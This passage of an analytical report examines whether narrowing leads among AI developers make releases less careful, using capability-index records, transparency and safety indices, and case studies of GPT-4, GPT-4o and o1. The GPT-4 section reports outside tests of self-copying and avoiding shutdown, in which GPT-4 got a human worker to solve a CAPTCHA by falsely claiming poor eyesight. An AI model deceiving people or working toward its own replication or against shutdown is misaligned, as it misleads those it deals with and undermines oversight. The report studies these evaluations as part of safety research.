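The losses overlap, so the last row is smaller than their sum. Even in that row, OpenAI led on nearly three days in four. Its total time in the lead is therefore much more certain than who led in a particular month, especially between November 2025 and April 2026, when almost every change of leader was within the margin of error.

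Which developer leads can also depend on the index, and even on the version of the index. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the same score, 53, on its composite index. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores for the same models on version 4.1.1 of that index, which uses a different scale. Fable 5.1 leads on that version with 65.7, and Astra is fourth with 61.2, behind three Anthropic models. The 86 per cent figure applies only to the ECI, and a count based on another index could be quite different.

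### Why a short stay doesn't mean a small gap

Suppose a company releases a slightly better model every month, and its closest rival improves at the same rate but stays five points behind. Over a year, 12 models each hold the top spot for a month, but the gap between the companies never changes.

A developer's lead can grow even as its top model is replaced, as happened in the spring of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro started 2.4 points ahead of the best rival, Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude Opus 4.7 reduced that lead to 1.6 points in mid-April. A week later, GPT-5.5 Pro replaced GPT-5.4 Pro, which had held the top spot for 49 days, and OpenAI's lead grew to 5.0 points.

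Even when a rival ends a model's time in first place, the length of that time is a poor guide to the size of the lead. GPT-5.2 Pro started 1.3 points ahead and stayed in first place for 56 days. GPT-5.5 Pro started 5.0 points ahead, but Claude Fable 5 matched it after 47 days. Companies release major models at irregular intervals, so a company with a small lead may keep it for months if its rivals have no new model ready.

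Faster progress also shortens stays at the top, because a lead of the same size in points is then worth fewer months.

The Decoder adds that the jumps between leaders are now faster but smaller. The table supports this for the period since late 2024. o1-mini and o1 each raised the record by more than six points, and no model since has raised it by more than 3.4. But the earlier records of 2024 were also small steps, so the jumps have not shrunk steadily. And when the old and new leaders both come from OpenAI, the size of the jump doesn't measure OpenAI's lead over a rival.

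### Crowding on the Arena leaderboard

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) gives better evidence that capability gaps have narrowed, because it measures them directly. It uses Arena ratings for 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. Arena rates models separately in categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing, and the study follows eight of these.

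Averaged over the categories, the rating gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53 per cent from July 2024 to September 2026, the gap to the 20th by 61 per cent, and the gap to the 50th by 66 per cent. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4, so the gaps did not narrow only because a few companies filled the top places with many versions of their models.

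The gap between the top model and the 10th may have fallen partly because more models are listed. If models are spread evenly over a fixed range of ratings, the 10th of 100 is about 9 per cent of the range below the top, and the 10th of 200 is about 4.5 per cent below. But new developers near the top are still real competitors, and in some theoretical models of races, a larger number of competitors raises the risk by itself.

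The figures also leave out the gap between the best developer and the second best, which matters most for the closeness hypothesis. Many developers can cluster behind the leader while its lead over its nearest rival grows. OpenAI's lead over its closest rival on the ECI grew between December 2025 and April 2026, in the middle of a period when Raman and colleagues found that the gaps across the field as a whole were shrinking.

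Raman and colleagues also asked where developers improve most. For each new release, they compared the gain in a category with how far the developer had been behind the best rival in that category. In simplified form, their equation is

$$\text{gain} = u + c + \beta \times \text{gap} + \text{error}$$

Here *u* is the developer's usual gain in that category, *c* reflects how fast the category moved in the quarter of the release, and the error covers everything else. The estimate of β is 0.48, so a developer that was ten points further behind in a category tended to gain 4.8 points more in it with its next release.

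The standard error is about 0.12, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance, and the coefficient is positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to include. A rating that is too low by chance could produce a similar pattern, because it makes both the gap and the next gain look larger. Raman and colleagues checked for this and concluded that noise alone doesn't explain the result.

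The 0.48 coefficient comes from comparing larger gaps with smaller ones after removing each developer's usual gain, and the leader may improve in the meantime, so it doesn't mean that each release closes half the gap. The relationship was also strongest among weaker models, which makes it better evidence about the field catching up than about the contest for first place. Raman and colleagues state that their data can't establish a cause, so the result doesn't show that pressure from the leaderboard makes developers improve where they lag.

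The models still differ in their strengths and weaknesses. In 29 of the study's 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was either relatively strong in every quarter or relatively weak in every quarter.

### Chinese and open-weight models

Every model in the table of records comes from an American company. Epoch AI estimates that between 2023 and the end of 2025 the best Chinese model was on average seven months behind the best American one. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4. To measure the lag on a given day, Epoch AI took the best Chinese score and found the last date when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal.

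The same rule gives a slightly shorter lag in the July 2026 table. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 when it came out on 19 May 2026. American models first passed that score by more than a point on 11 December 2025, with GPT-5.2 Pro, so the lag was a little over five months. Without the one-point allowance, it was six months.

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from January to late May 2026. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the difference between this four-month lag and the seven-month lag for Chinese models must come largely from the method and the period measured.

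Epoch AI's four-month estimate depends heavily on its method. Epoch repeatedly drew random samples of the benchmark scores and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. This threshold favours the open model when the comparison is uncertain, so noisier scores make the lag look shorter. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rises to six months. That fits better with the eight-point gap, which equals six to seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

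Epoch AI thinks its estimates of how far open-weight models lag may still be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers work harder at improving public scores. The leading American companies also hold back some of their strongest models, so the comparison doesn't include them.

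## Signs that a release was careful or hurried

Race models link the gap between rivals to release caution, meaning the care a developer takes before and at a release. Caution is much harder to observe than the gap, because most of it happens inside the company. Outsiders rely on six signs: how long the developer tested the finished model, how many days it gave outside testers, whether it published a system card at launch, whether it restricted access, whether it delayed or cancelled anything, and whether it kept its promises.

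### Time spent testing

The time between finishing a model and releasing it is the most direct sign, but usually only the developer knows it. Outsiders learn it if a system card, an executive or a leak reveals when training ended. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all failed the question about how long their flagship model took to build.

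A long wait between finishing a model and releasing it may mean careful testing, but it may also mean that the company was short of chips or unhappy with the first version. A short wait may be due to automation. If software can run overnight the tests that used to take a team two weeks, the developer can release almost two weeks earlier without checking any less. It is also unclear when the wait begins, since developers keep adjusting models after the main training run and can start testing early versions.

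System cards, testers' reports and the press sometimes say how many days outside testers had. How much the testers could learn also depends on what they were able to do with the model. They may learn more in three days with a version that never refuses a request than in three weeks with the public version, because its refusals hide some of its abilities.

It also leaves out whether the testers depend on the developer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered their outside testers money. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that such payments can create conflicts of interest. OpenAI also told the institute that outside testing ended only after a period of broad use inside the company, so tests that finished before the public release came too late to cover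 that internal use.

### System cards

The easiest sign to record is whether a system card appeared on release day, because anyone can check it. Wan and colleagues used a slightly stricter standard, which required a company to test its flagship model for risks before release and publish the results at release. Only four of the 13 companies met it: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Twelve published tests of their models' capabilities, which also help sell the models.

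A long model card can still report limited testing. Only IBM published the code and prompts that would let others repeat its risk tests. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model it assessed. These trials compare how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without the model's help, so they measure the risk more directly than a written exam for the model.

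A missing model card can make a release look less careful than it was, because the company may have done the tests but been slow to write them up. Publishing finished results causes almost no delay, so a missing card is better evidence of secrecy than of the trade-off between safety and speed that models of AI races describe.

### Restrictions, delays and cancellations

Restricted access is easy to see because companies usually announce who can use a new model, but the reason for it is harder to establish. Developers may limit access because a model is dangerous or because they lack the computing power to serve everyone. Some staged releases are also routine. Google told Wan and colleagues that it may test a model internally, then give it to trusted testers, then to a small share of users, and add countries and languages in phases.

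Sometimes the government restricts a model, and such restrictions aren't evidence that the developer was careful. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds. According to the Future of Life Institute, similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

The public learns of delays and cancellations from company statements and the press. People can recognize a delay only if they knew the planned date, so a company that never announces dates never seems late. Companies also have a reason to cite safety when they delay a model because it is disappointing. A delay is better evidence of care if the developer names a specific problem and explains what it changed before release. Cancelling a strong product is better evidence still, because the company gives up more revenue than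 it would by cancelling a weak one.

### Broken promises

Watchdog groups and journalists compare what companies promise with what those companies do. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels.

DeepSeek and Mistral have published no safety framework, so they could look better than Anthropic if judged only by broken promises. Rewriting a pledge is also different from ignoring one that is still in force, although both leave the public with less protection.

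A company can also appear to have broken a promise when it has only failed to publish what it did. Wan and colleagues cite a count by Wang and colleagues (2025) of 16 companies that had made security promises to the Biden administration. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Wan and colleagues later found that eight of the 13 companies they studied disclosed such measures, partly because the index had prompted them to. Some of the companies that had published nothing may have been protecting their weights all along.

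### Two industry-wide indices

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longer-running of two attempts to track company practices over time. Its average score rose by 21 points and then fell by 17.

| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Average out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' own search | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports by the companies | 58 |
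| December 2025 | 13 | Reports by 7 companies, researchers' search for 6 | 41 |

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports the latest fall in transparency scores but warns that the criteria changed. Of the 100 questions in the 2025 edition, 55 are new and only nine are unchanged. Many of the revised questions are stricter.

The change in who supplied the information matters at least as much. In 2024, companies could earn points by putting new facts in their reports, and the average company did so on about 17 questions. In the 2025 edition, the seven companies that wrote reports averaged 54 points, and the six that didn't averaged 25. Comparing only companies that wrote reports shrinks the fall in the average score from 17 points to about four. This comparison may be biased too, because companies that expected a bad score may have declined to take part. Still, the scores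 provide little evidence that the typical company became much more secretive.

The AI Safety Index bears more directly on caution. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the overall score is an average across the areas. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, also campaigns on AI risk, and one of the indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

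The previous edition came out on 2 December 2025 and covered eight companies (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). The table shows both indices for the best-known developers.

| Developer | Transparency, 2025 (change since 2024) | Safety grade, winter 2025 | Safety grade, summer 2026 | Risk assessment, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 (−5) | C+ | C+ | C+ |
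| Google | 41 (−6) | C | C | C+ |
| OpenAI | 35 (−14) | C+ | C | C+ |
| DeepSeek | 32 (new) | D | F | F |
| Meta | 31 (−29) | D | D+ | D+ |
| Mistral | 18 (−37) | not graded | F | F |
| xAI | 14 (new) | D | F | D− |

Of the eight companies in both editions, four got a lower grade in 2026, three stayed the same and Meta improved. OpenAI was one of the four whose grade fell, but its score of 2.28 was just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+.

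The last column is the most relevant to release caution because it covers testing before release, including outside testing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all got a C+. These three have set every ECI record since 2023, so the grades can't show whether the leader is more or less careful than the other two.

The companies further behind got worse grades, which fits the hypothesis that being behind raises risk, but there are other explanations. Chinese developers, for example, face binding national rules and may see less need for the voluntary commitments that earn credit in the index. The transparency scores also don't follow the same order. The top three in 2025 were IBM with 95, Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66, and none of them has held the top ECI score. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies disclose more because they sell to businesses, which want to know what they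 are buying.

### How often developers release

The median time between releases of OpenAI models that set ECI records fell from 120 days (GPT-4 to o3) to 56 days (o3 to GPT-5.5 Pro).

| Developer | Earlier intervals | Later intervals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Median of 120 days (5 intervals, March 2023 to April 2025) | Median of 56 days (7 intervals, April 2025 to April 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | 238 days, Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | 93 days, Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro |
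| Anthropic | 112 days, Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70 days, Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, then 54 days to Claude Fable 5 |

The OpenAI figures depend on what counts as a new model. Two of its 2025 records, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, were Pro variants of models already on sale. If these are excluded, OpenAI still took about four months between records throughout 2025 and sped up only in 2026, with intervals of 56, 28 and 49 days. The figures for Google DeepMind and Anthropic come from a handful of releases, so they show only that the direction is similar.

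A company that releases a model every eight weeks can still test each one for four months if it works on several at once, so short intervals between releases don't necessarily mean short tests. Frequent releases may also be smaller, with less new behaviour to check in each.

Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, shows that a firm's releases can follow an uneven rhythm even when it has no rivals. In his theoretical model, a single firm chooses between cheap updates that are easy to reverse and expensive overhauls that are not, and decides how often to publish results about performance and safety. When it is close to an overhaul, the firm does best to stop publishing for a while, because new results would unsettle customers' beliefs about the product. Buhai predicts long quiet periods, runs of small updates and a drop in publications just before a major release. He doesn't test these predictions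 on real releases. But if he is right, a developer that stops publishing safety results before a launch may be managing its reputation, so its silence is poor evidence of either haste or care.

### Do these trends follow the narrowing of leads?

Whether closer races coincide with less careful releases depends on which gap one looks at. On the Arena leaderboard, the gap between the top model and the tenth fell by about half from July 2024 to September 2026. Over roughly the same period, releases became more frequent, the average transparency score fell, and four leading developers weakened their pledges to pause. We would expect these trends if competition made developers less careful.

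Changes in the gap between first and second place fit poorly with the idea that close races make developers hurry. OpenAI's lead on the ECI was 1.3 points after its December 2025 release and 5.0 points after its April 2026 release, and it released record-setting models fastest between those two dates. If closeness made OpenAI hurry, its releases should have slowed as that lead grew. The average transparency score also rose between the 2023 and 2024 editions, as GPT-4 lost its year-long lead. The largest falls afterwards were at Meta and Mistral, neither of which was in the lead.

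Even a perfect match with the transparency index would be weak evidence. The index has only three averages, so it has moved twice, once up and once down. A series that went up or down at random would match both movements one time in four.

Lawsuits and new laws also affected what companies disclosed in these years. Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, which lowers transparency scores however close the race is. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the EU and the US approached. Safety documents could therefore get longer as the race got closer, even if the race made companies less careful.

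Short leads may also be a result of hurried releases rather than their cause. If every developer releases sooner, each model spends less time at the top. Extra months of testing reduce measured leads too, so a small gap at release can result from caution, though it can also give developers a reason to be less careful.

### What to record for each release

Individual releases are a better test, because the same developer can be far ahead at one launch and level with a rival at another. Comparing releases requires the same facts about each one.

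| Fact | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Gap before release | ECI score of the developer's best public model minus that of the best rival, just before the launch |
| Gap after release | The same calculation with the new model included |
| Catch-up time | Days until a rival releases a model that scores at least as high |
| Source of the lead | A new way of training or running models (a new-method lead), or more computing power than rivals have used (a compute lead) |
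| Signs of caution | Testing time, outside testing, system card, access limits, delays or cancellations, and broken promises |

For GPT-5.5 Pro, the gap was 1.6 points before the release and 5.0 points after it. A test of whether close races make releases less careful should use the 1.6-point gap, because the new model produced the larger one. The 1.6 points only approximate how close the race was, because they leave out unreleased models.

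The source of a lead affects how long the leader can expect to stay ahead. A rival may be able to copy a new method within months, but may have to build data centres to match a much larger supply of computing power. A leader that expects rivals to catch up quickly has less time for testing, even if its lead in points is large.

The signs of caution are more informative separately than as a single score. A developer might give outside testers a month but publish no model card, and an average would hide both facts. Where nobody has disclosed how long testing took, the right entry is "unknown", because assuming that the testing was rushed would make developers look reckless for being secretive.

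## GPT-4 and GPT-4o, released with a long lead and with a short one

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024. No rival matched GPT-4 on the ECI for almost a year, while Anthropic overtook GPT-4o in 38 days. Comparing two releases by the same company removes some of the differences between developers that could distort the comparison. If a small lead makes the leader less careful, we would expect OpenAI to have taken more care with GPT-4 than with GPT-4o.

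### Seven months of work on GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before releasing it on 14 March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and changes to the model, and had begun testing unfinished versions earlier. One reason it gave for taking six months was the danger of a race that would lower safety standards and speed up AI development.

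OpenAI spent some of this time on ordinary product work. A newly trained language model only continues whatever text it receives, so OpenAI had to turn GPT-4 into a usable assistant. It had people rank the model's answers, then trained GPT-4 further to give the kind of answer they preferred. This made the model both more useful and safer. By the end, GPT-4 complied with forbidden requests 82 per cent less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

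More than 50 outside experts, in fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk and cybersecurity, looked for ways to make GPT-4 do harm. They found that it could shorten research into unconventional weapons, in some cases by several hours, but they couldn't get it to design new biochemical substances. One tester connected an early version to search and purchasing tools, and it found a purchasable chemical similar to a leukaemia drug. OpenAI warned that the same method could find substitutes for dangerous compounds.

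The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers, acquire money and avoid being shut down. GPT-4 failed, although in one test it got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. OpenAI gave ARC only earlier versions of the model, not the final one, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. ARC also couldn't train the model further to see what else it might do. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to test the final version and train it further before anyone could reliably judge the released model.

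OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before the release. It had already tested several similar versions, but it spent most of the seven months on models that the public never used.

GPT-4 does well on the signs of caution that outsiders can check. OpenAI tested the model for months, involved outside experts, and published a system card describing the risks on release day. It also appended the card to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

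### The forecasters' advice

OpenAI also worried about how the launch would affect other companies. It recruited forecasters with good records in prediction competitions and asked how the timing, publicity and sale of GPT-4 would affect the race. They predicted that several changes would slow the race, including waiting another six months and launching more quietly than with GPT-3.

OpenAI said it doubted a quiet launch would work because its recent releases had shown that keeping quiet achieves little when a product offers something new that anyone can try. It gave no reason for rejecting the delay.

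OpenAI could have released GPT-4 later and still come first. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, the first model to beat GPT-4, came out about 18 months after GPT-4 finished training. OpenAI spent seven of those months preparing its release. With the forecasters' delay, it would have released GPT-4 13 months after training, still about five months before Claude 3 Opus. But OpenAI couldn't have known this in March 2023, and a developer that doesn't know the size of its lead may not use all the time it has.

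The forecasters were considering how releasing a model can make rivals less careful, even if its developer has tested it thoroughly. This harm differs from the one in the 2013 race model, where the danger comes from the winner's own AI. ChatGPT had already made a rival less careful. After its success in late 2022, Google created a fast track through its internal reviews, known as the "green lane", to get AI products out sooner.

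### GPT-4 in Bing

The public was using GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, opened a preview of a new Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023, five weeks before GPT-4's launch. On launch day, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on a version of GPT-4. Users of the preview soon reported hostile and erratic replies, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

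Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, defended this way of working, telling Axios that month, "You have to get it out and test it with people." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes him and criticizes companies for testing products on the public before making them safe in the lab.

Counting Bing as the first public use of GPT-4 shortens the gap after the end of training from seven months to about six. The Bing release also complicates the idea that a long lead gives a developer time to be careful. OpenAI had the best model, but its partner Microsoft had a commercial reason to hurry, since it was far behind Google in search and saw a chance to win some of that market.

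### How rivals reached GPT-4's level

Anthropic's Claude 2, released in July 2023, scored 119.4 on the ECI. That was 6.5 points below GPT-4, or about ten months of progress at the frontier's pace in those years. Neither Anthropic nor Google got closer that year in Epoch AI's table. Claude 2.1, released in November, scored 117.9, and Gemini 1.0 Pro, released in December, scored 116.7.

Claude 3 Opus then scored 126.9, one point above GPT-4. Epoch AI dates the model to 29 February 2024, although Anthropic released it on 4 March. The 14 May version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 127.1. Google may have reached GPT-4's level before Anthropic, because it announced an earlier version on 15 February, but Epoch AI has no score for that version.

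The size of GPT-4's lead is less certain than its duration. OpenAI's June 2023 update of GPT-4 scored 121.7, four points below the original and only 2.4 points above Claude 2.

The computing power used for training helps explain the delay. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, more than five times as many as Claude 2. The table gives other models' training compute as a multiple of GPT-4's.

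| Model | Release | ECI | Training compute (GPT-4 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 1 |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 119.4 | 0.2 (speculative) |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 120.9 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.9 | Unknown |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 127.1 | Unknown |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 125.4 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.3 (speculative) |
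| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 127.5 | 1 |

Epoch AI gives no compute figure for the two models that matter most here, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most of the other models that passed GPT-4 by July 2024 used at least as much compute, which suggests that GPT-4 had a compute lead and that rivals partly closed it by using more. But Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came within half a point of GPT-4 with a seventh of the compute, so by the summer of 2024 better methods could replace most of the compute GPT-4 had needed.

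### The race before GPT-4o

OpenAI had regained the top score by the time it released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, but the best models were very close:

| Model | Developer | Release | ECI | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 February | 126.9 | 124.5–131.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 9 April | 127.6 | 124.9–131.5 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May | 128.8 | 125.9–132.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 14 May | 127.1 | 124.3–131.7 |

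OpenAI led by 0.7 points before the release and 1.9 points after it, or between six weeks and three months of progress, depending on whether the faster or the slower pace is used. The ranges all overlap with one another, so OpenAI may not have been ahead at all.

### A week of safety tests

By 2024 OpenAI had a formal procedure for the most serious risks, called the Preparedness Framework. Under it, OpenAI tests each new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks or with biological and similar weapons, to persuade people, and to act on its own. OpenAI may release a model only if the risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower. GPT-4o was the first big test of these rules.

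The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests into one week to meet a launch date set by its leaders. Three people familiar with the matter described pressure on the safety team to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

Besides the critics, a member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed the single week. He thought the time was sufficient but tight, and said the team was rethinking its whole approach. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future.

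The team had prepared for the rush by rehearsing for a few weeks and having human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a real safeguard, but it meant OpenAI would keep the launch date even if the tests went badly.

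Other tests took much longer than a week. Outside experts tested GPT-4o from early March to late June, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). Much of their work concerned speech, the model's main new feature, which OpenAI held back at launch. OpenAI said there were more than 70 of these experts in an account of its safety practices, and more than 100 in the system card. METR and another outside group, Apollo Research, examined the model only after its text version was on sale.

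OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card on 8 August, 87 days after releasing the model. It rated three of the four risks low and persuasion barely medium, because GPT-4o's political messages outperformed human-written ones in three of 12 comparisons. The model solved 19 per cent of high-school-level hacking challenges and almost none at higher levels. It failed all 100 attempts at copying itself and gathering resources unaided.

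These results support the staff who expected GPT-4o to pass, but they don't show that a week would have been long enough to understand a dangerous model, or to persuade the leadership to stop a launch it had already scheduled.

### Comparing the two releases

| | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Gap before release | Not reliably measured | 0.7 points |
| Gap after release | 6.5 points over Claude 2, four months later | 1.9 points |
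| Catch-up time | 352 days | 38 days |
| Source of the lead | Probably compute | Unclear |
| Testing time | Six months of safety work | One week for the Preparedness tests, total unknown |
| Outside testing | More than 50 experts; ARC before release, on earlier versions | More than 70 experts; METR and Apollo Research after release |
| System card | At launch | 87 days later |
| Access | In Bing five weeks early | Speech held back |

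The pattern fits the closeness hypothesis, but the most striking contrast compares all of OpenAI's safety work on GPT-4, which took six months, with one set of tests on GPT-4o, which took a week. The only test date OpenAI gives for GPT-4's launch version is four days before release, so that version may not have been tested for longer than GPT-4o's launch version. GPT-4o also had to pass tests with fixed limits, which didn't exist when OpenAI released GPT-4.

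The system cards are a fairer comparison. OpenAI published one immediately for GPT-4, when it was far ahead of its rivals, but took almost three months for GPT-4o, when it was level with them. Slow writing may explain part of the delay, but METR and Apollo Research did their work for the GPT-4o card after the launch, so OpenAI was also still gathering evidence.

### What else had changed

GPT-4o needed less testing than GPT-4 because it was a smaller advance. GPT-4 scored almost eight points above a later version of GPT-3.5, while GPT-4o scored 1.2 points above GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI described GPT-4o as equal to GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, at half the price to developers. Millions of people had already used models of that level for months. Even a developer with no rivals might reasonably have spent less time testing GPT-4o's text version than it spent testing GPT-4.

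OpenAI also had far more to sell by the time it released GPT-4o. ChatGPT did not exist when the company finished training GPT-4. Fortune (2024) reported that paid versions of ChatGPT were bringing in billions of dollars a year by the autumn of 2024, and Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024) described a company increasingly focused on products and on pleasing investors. The money at stake could explain why OpenAI hurried, even if its lead had not shrunk. GPT-4o came out the day before Google's annual developer conference, which fits either explanation, but the Post's article doesn't explain why OpenAI's leaders chose that date.

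These two releases also can't separate the effect of a narrow lead from the effect of being behind. OpenAI trailed Anthropic from 29 February to 9 April 2024, while outside experts were testing GPT-4o. The preparedness team knew by April that its schedule would be tight. OpenAI may have set the May release date while it was behind, while it was slightly ahead, or before either period.

The best-known staff departures came too late to have caused the squeeze. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team working on the dangers of far more advanced AI, resigned in the days after the launch, and Leike complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". But the staff had already been changing. Fortune (2024) reported that new recruits often came from product, sales and marketing, whereas earlier employees had tended to come from AI research or safety.

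Some of the problems began while OpenAI was far ahead. In July 2023, when GPT-4 led Claude 2 by more than six points, OpenAI promised Sutskever and Leike's team a fifth of its computing power. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reports that, according to its sources, the company never delivered. William Saunders, a research engineer who left in February 2024, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet launch dates. He resigned before Claude 3 Opus came out, so no public rival had matched GPT-4 during the rush he saw. People inside OpenAI may still have feared their rivals' unreleased models.

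## OpenAI's o1 and the spread of reasoning models

Anthropic overtook GPT-4o in June 2024, and OpenAI regained the top score on 12 September with o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. These were OpenAI's first reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The finished o1 followed in December. Rivals had their own reasoning models within months, although OpenAI kept o1's working hidden.

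### What was new in o1

Since 2022, people had been getting better answers from language models by asking them to think step by step. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes o1 as a specialised extension of that trick. OpenAI trained o1 to do this without being asked. According to the company's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The model got better at noticing its mistakes, splitting hard steps into easier ones and trying another approach when the first one failed.

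The other change was in how much computation the model uses to answer a question. o1's accuracy rose steadily with more time to think and with longer training. The effect was largest in mathematics, including on AIME, a hard exam for American high-school students.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9% | 45% | 74% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 13% | 57% | 83% |
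| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 51% | 73% | 77% |
| Programming contests, percentile among people | 11th | 62nd | 89th |

Giving GPT-4o 64 attempts at each AIME problem raised its score by only four points, so extra computation alone did not match the effect of the new training. In blind comparisons, people strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

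### The jump on the ECI

OpenAI was slightly behind just before the September release. An August version of GPT-4o scored 129.1, compared with 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table lists the best models from then on, using Epoch AI's July 2026 scores.

| Date | Model | Developer | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.0 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | 135.9 |
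| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 |
| 22 Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | Anthropic | 134.3 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 |
| 20 Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 139.7 |
| 21 Jan 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (updated) | Google DeepMind | 136.3 |
| 24 Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 141.8 |
| 25 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 144.9 |

The best score rose by 12.7 points in the six months to December, a gain that would have taken ten months at the average pace since April 2024. Epoch AI notes that frontier progress sped up at roughly the same time as the rise of reasoning models. But it estimates that the speed-up began in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, so reasoning models may not fully explain it.

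In October, Anthropic cut OpenAI's lead from 6.6 points to 2.2 with an update to a non-reasoning model. The finished o1 then widened the lead to 8.4 points, more than GPT-4's 6.5-point lead over Claude 2 in 2023. At the average pace, 8.4 points is almost seven months of progress. Google took 98 days to pass o1, or 110 counting from 5 December, when OpenAI first released it in ChatGPT.

### Signs of caution at the release

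OpenAI published a system card along with o1-preview and rated the model's overall risk as medium, the highest level its rules allowed for release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons*, the medium ratings were for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI rated the risks from hacking and the model acting on its own as low.

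OpenAI had rated GPT-4o low for weapons risk. It gave o1-preview a higher rating because the model helped trained experts plan attacks significantly more than a search engine did. But as *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* points out, results with experts don't show whether the model could help a novice.

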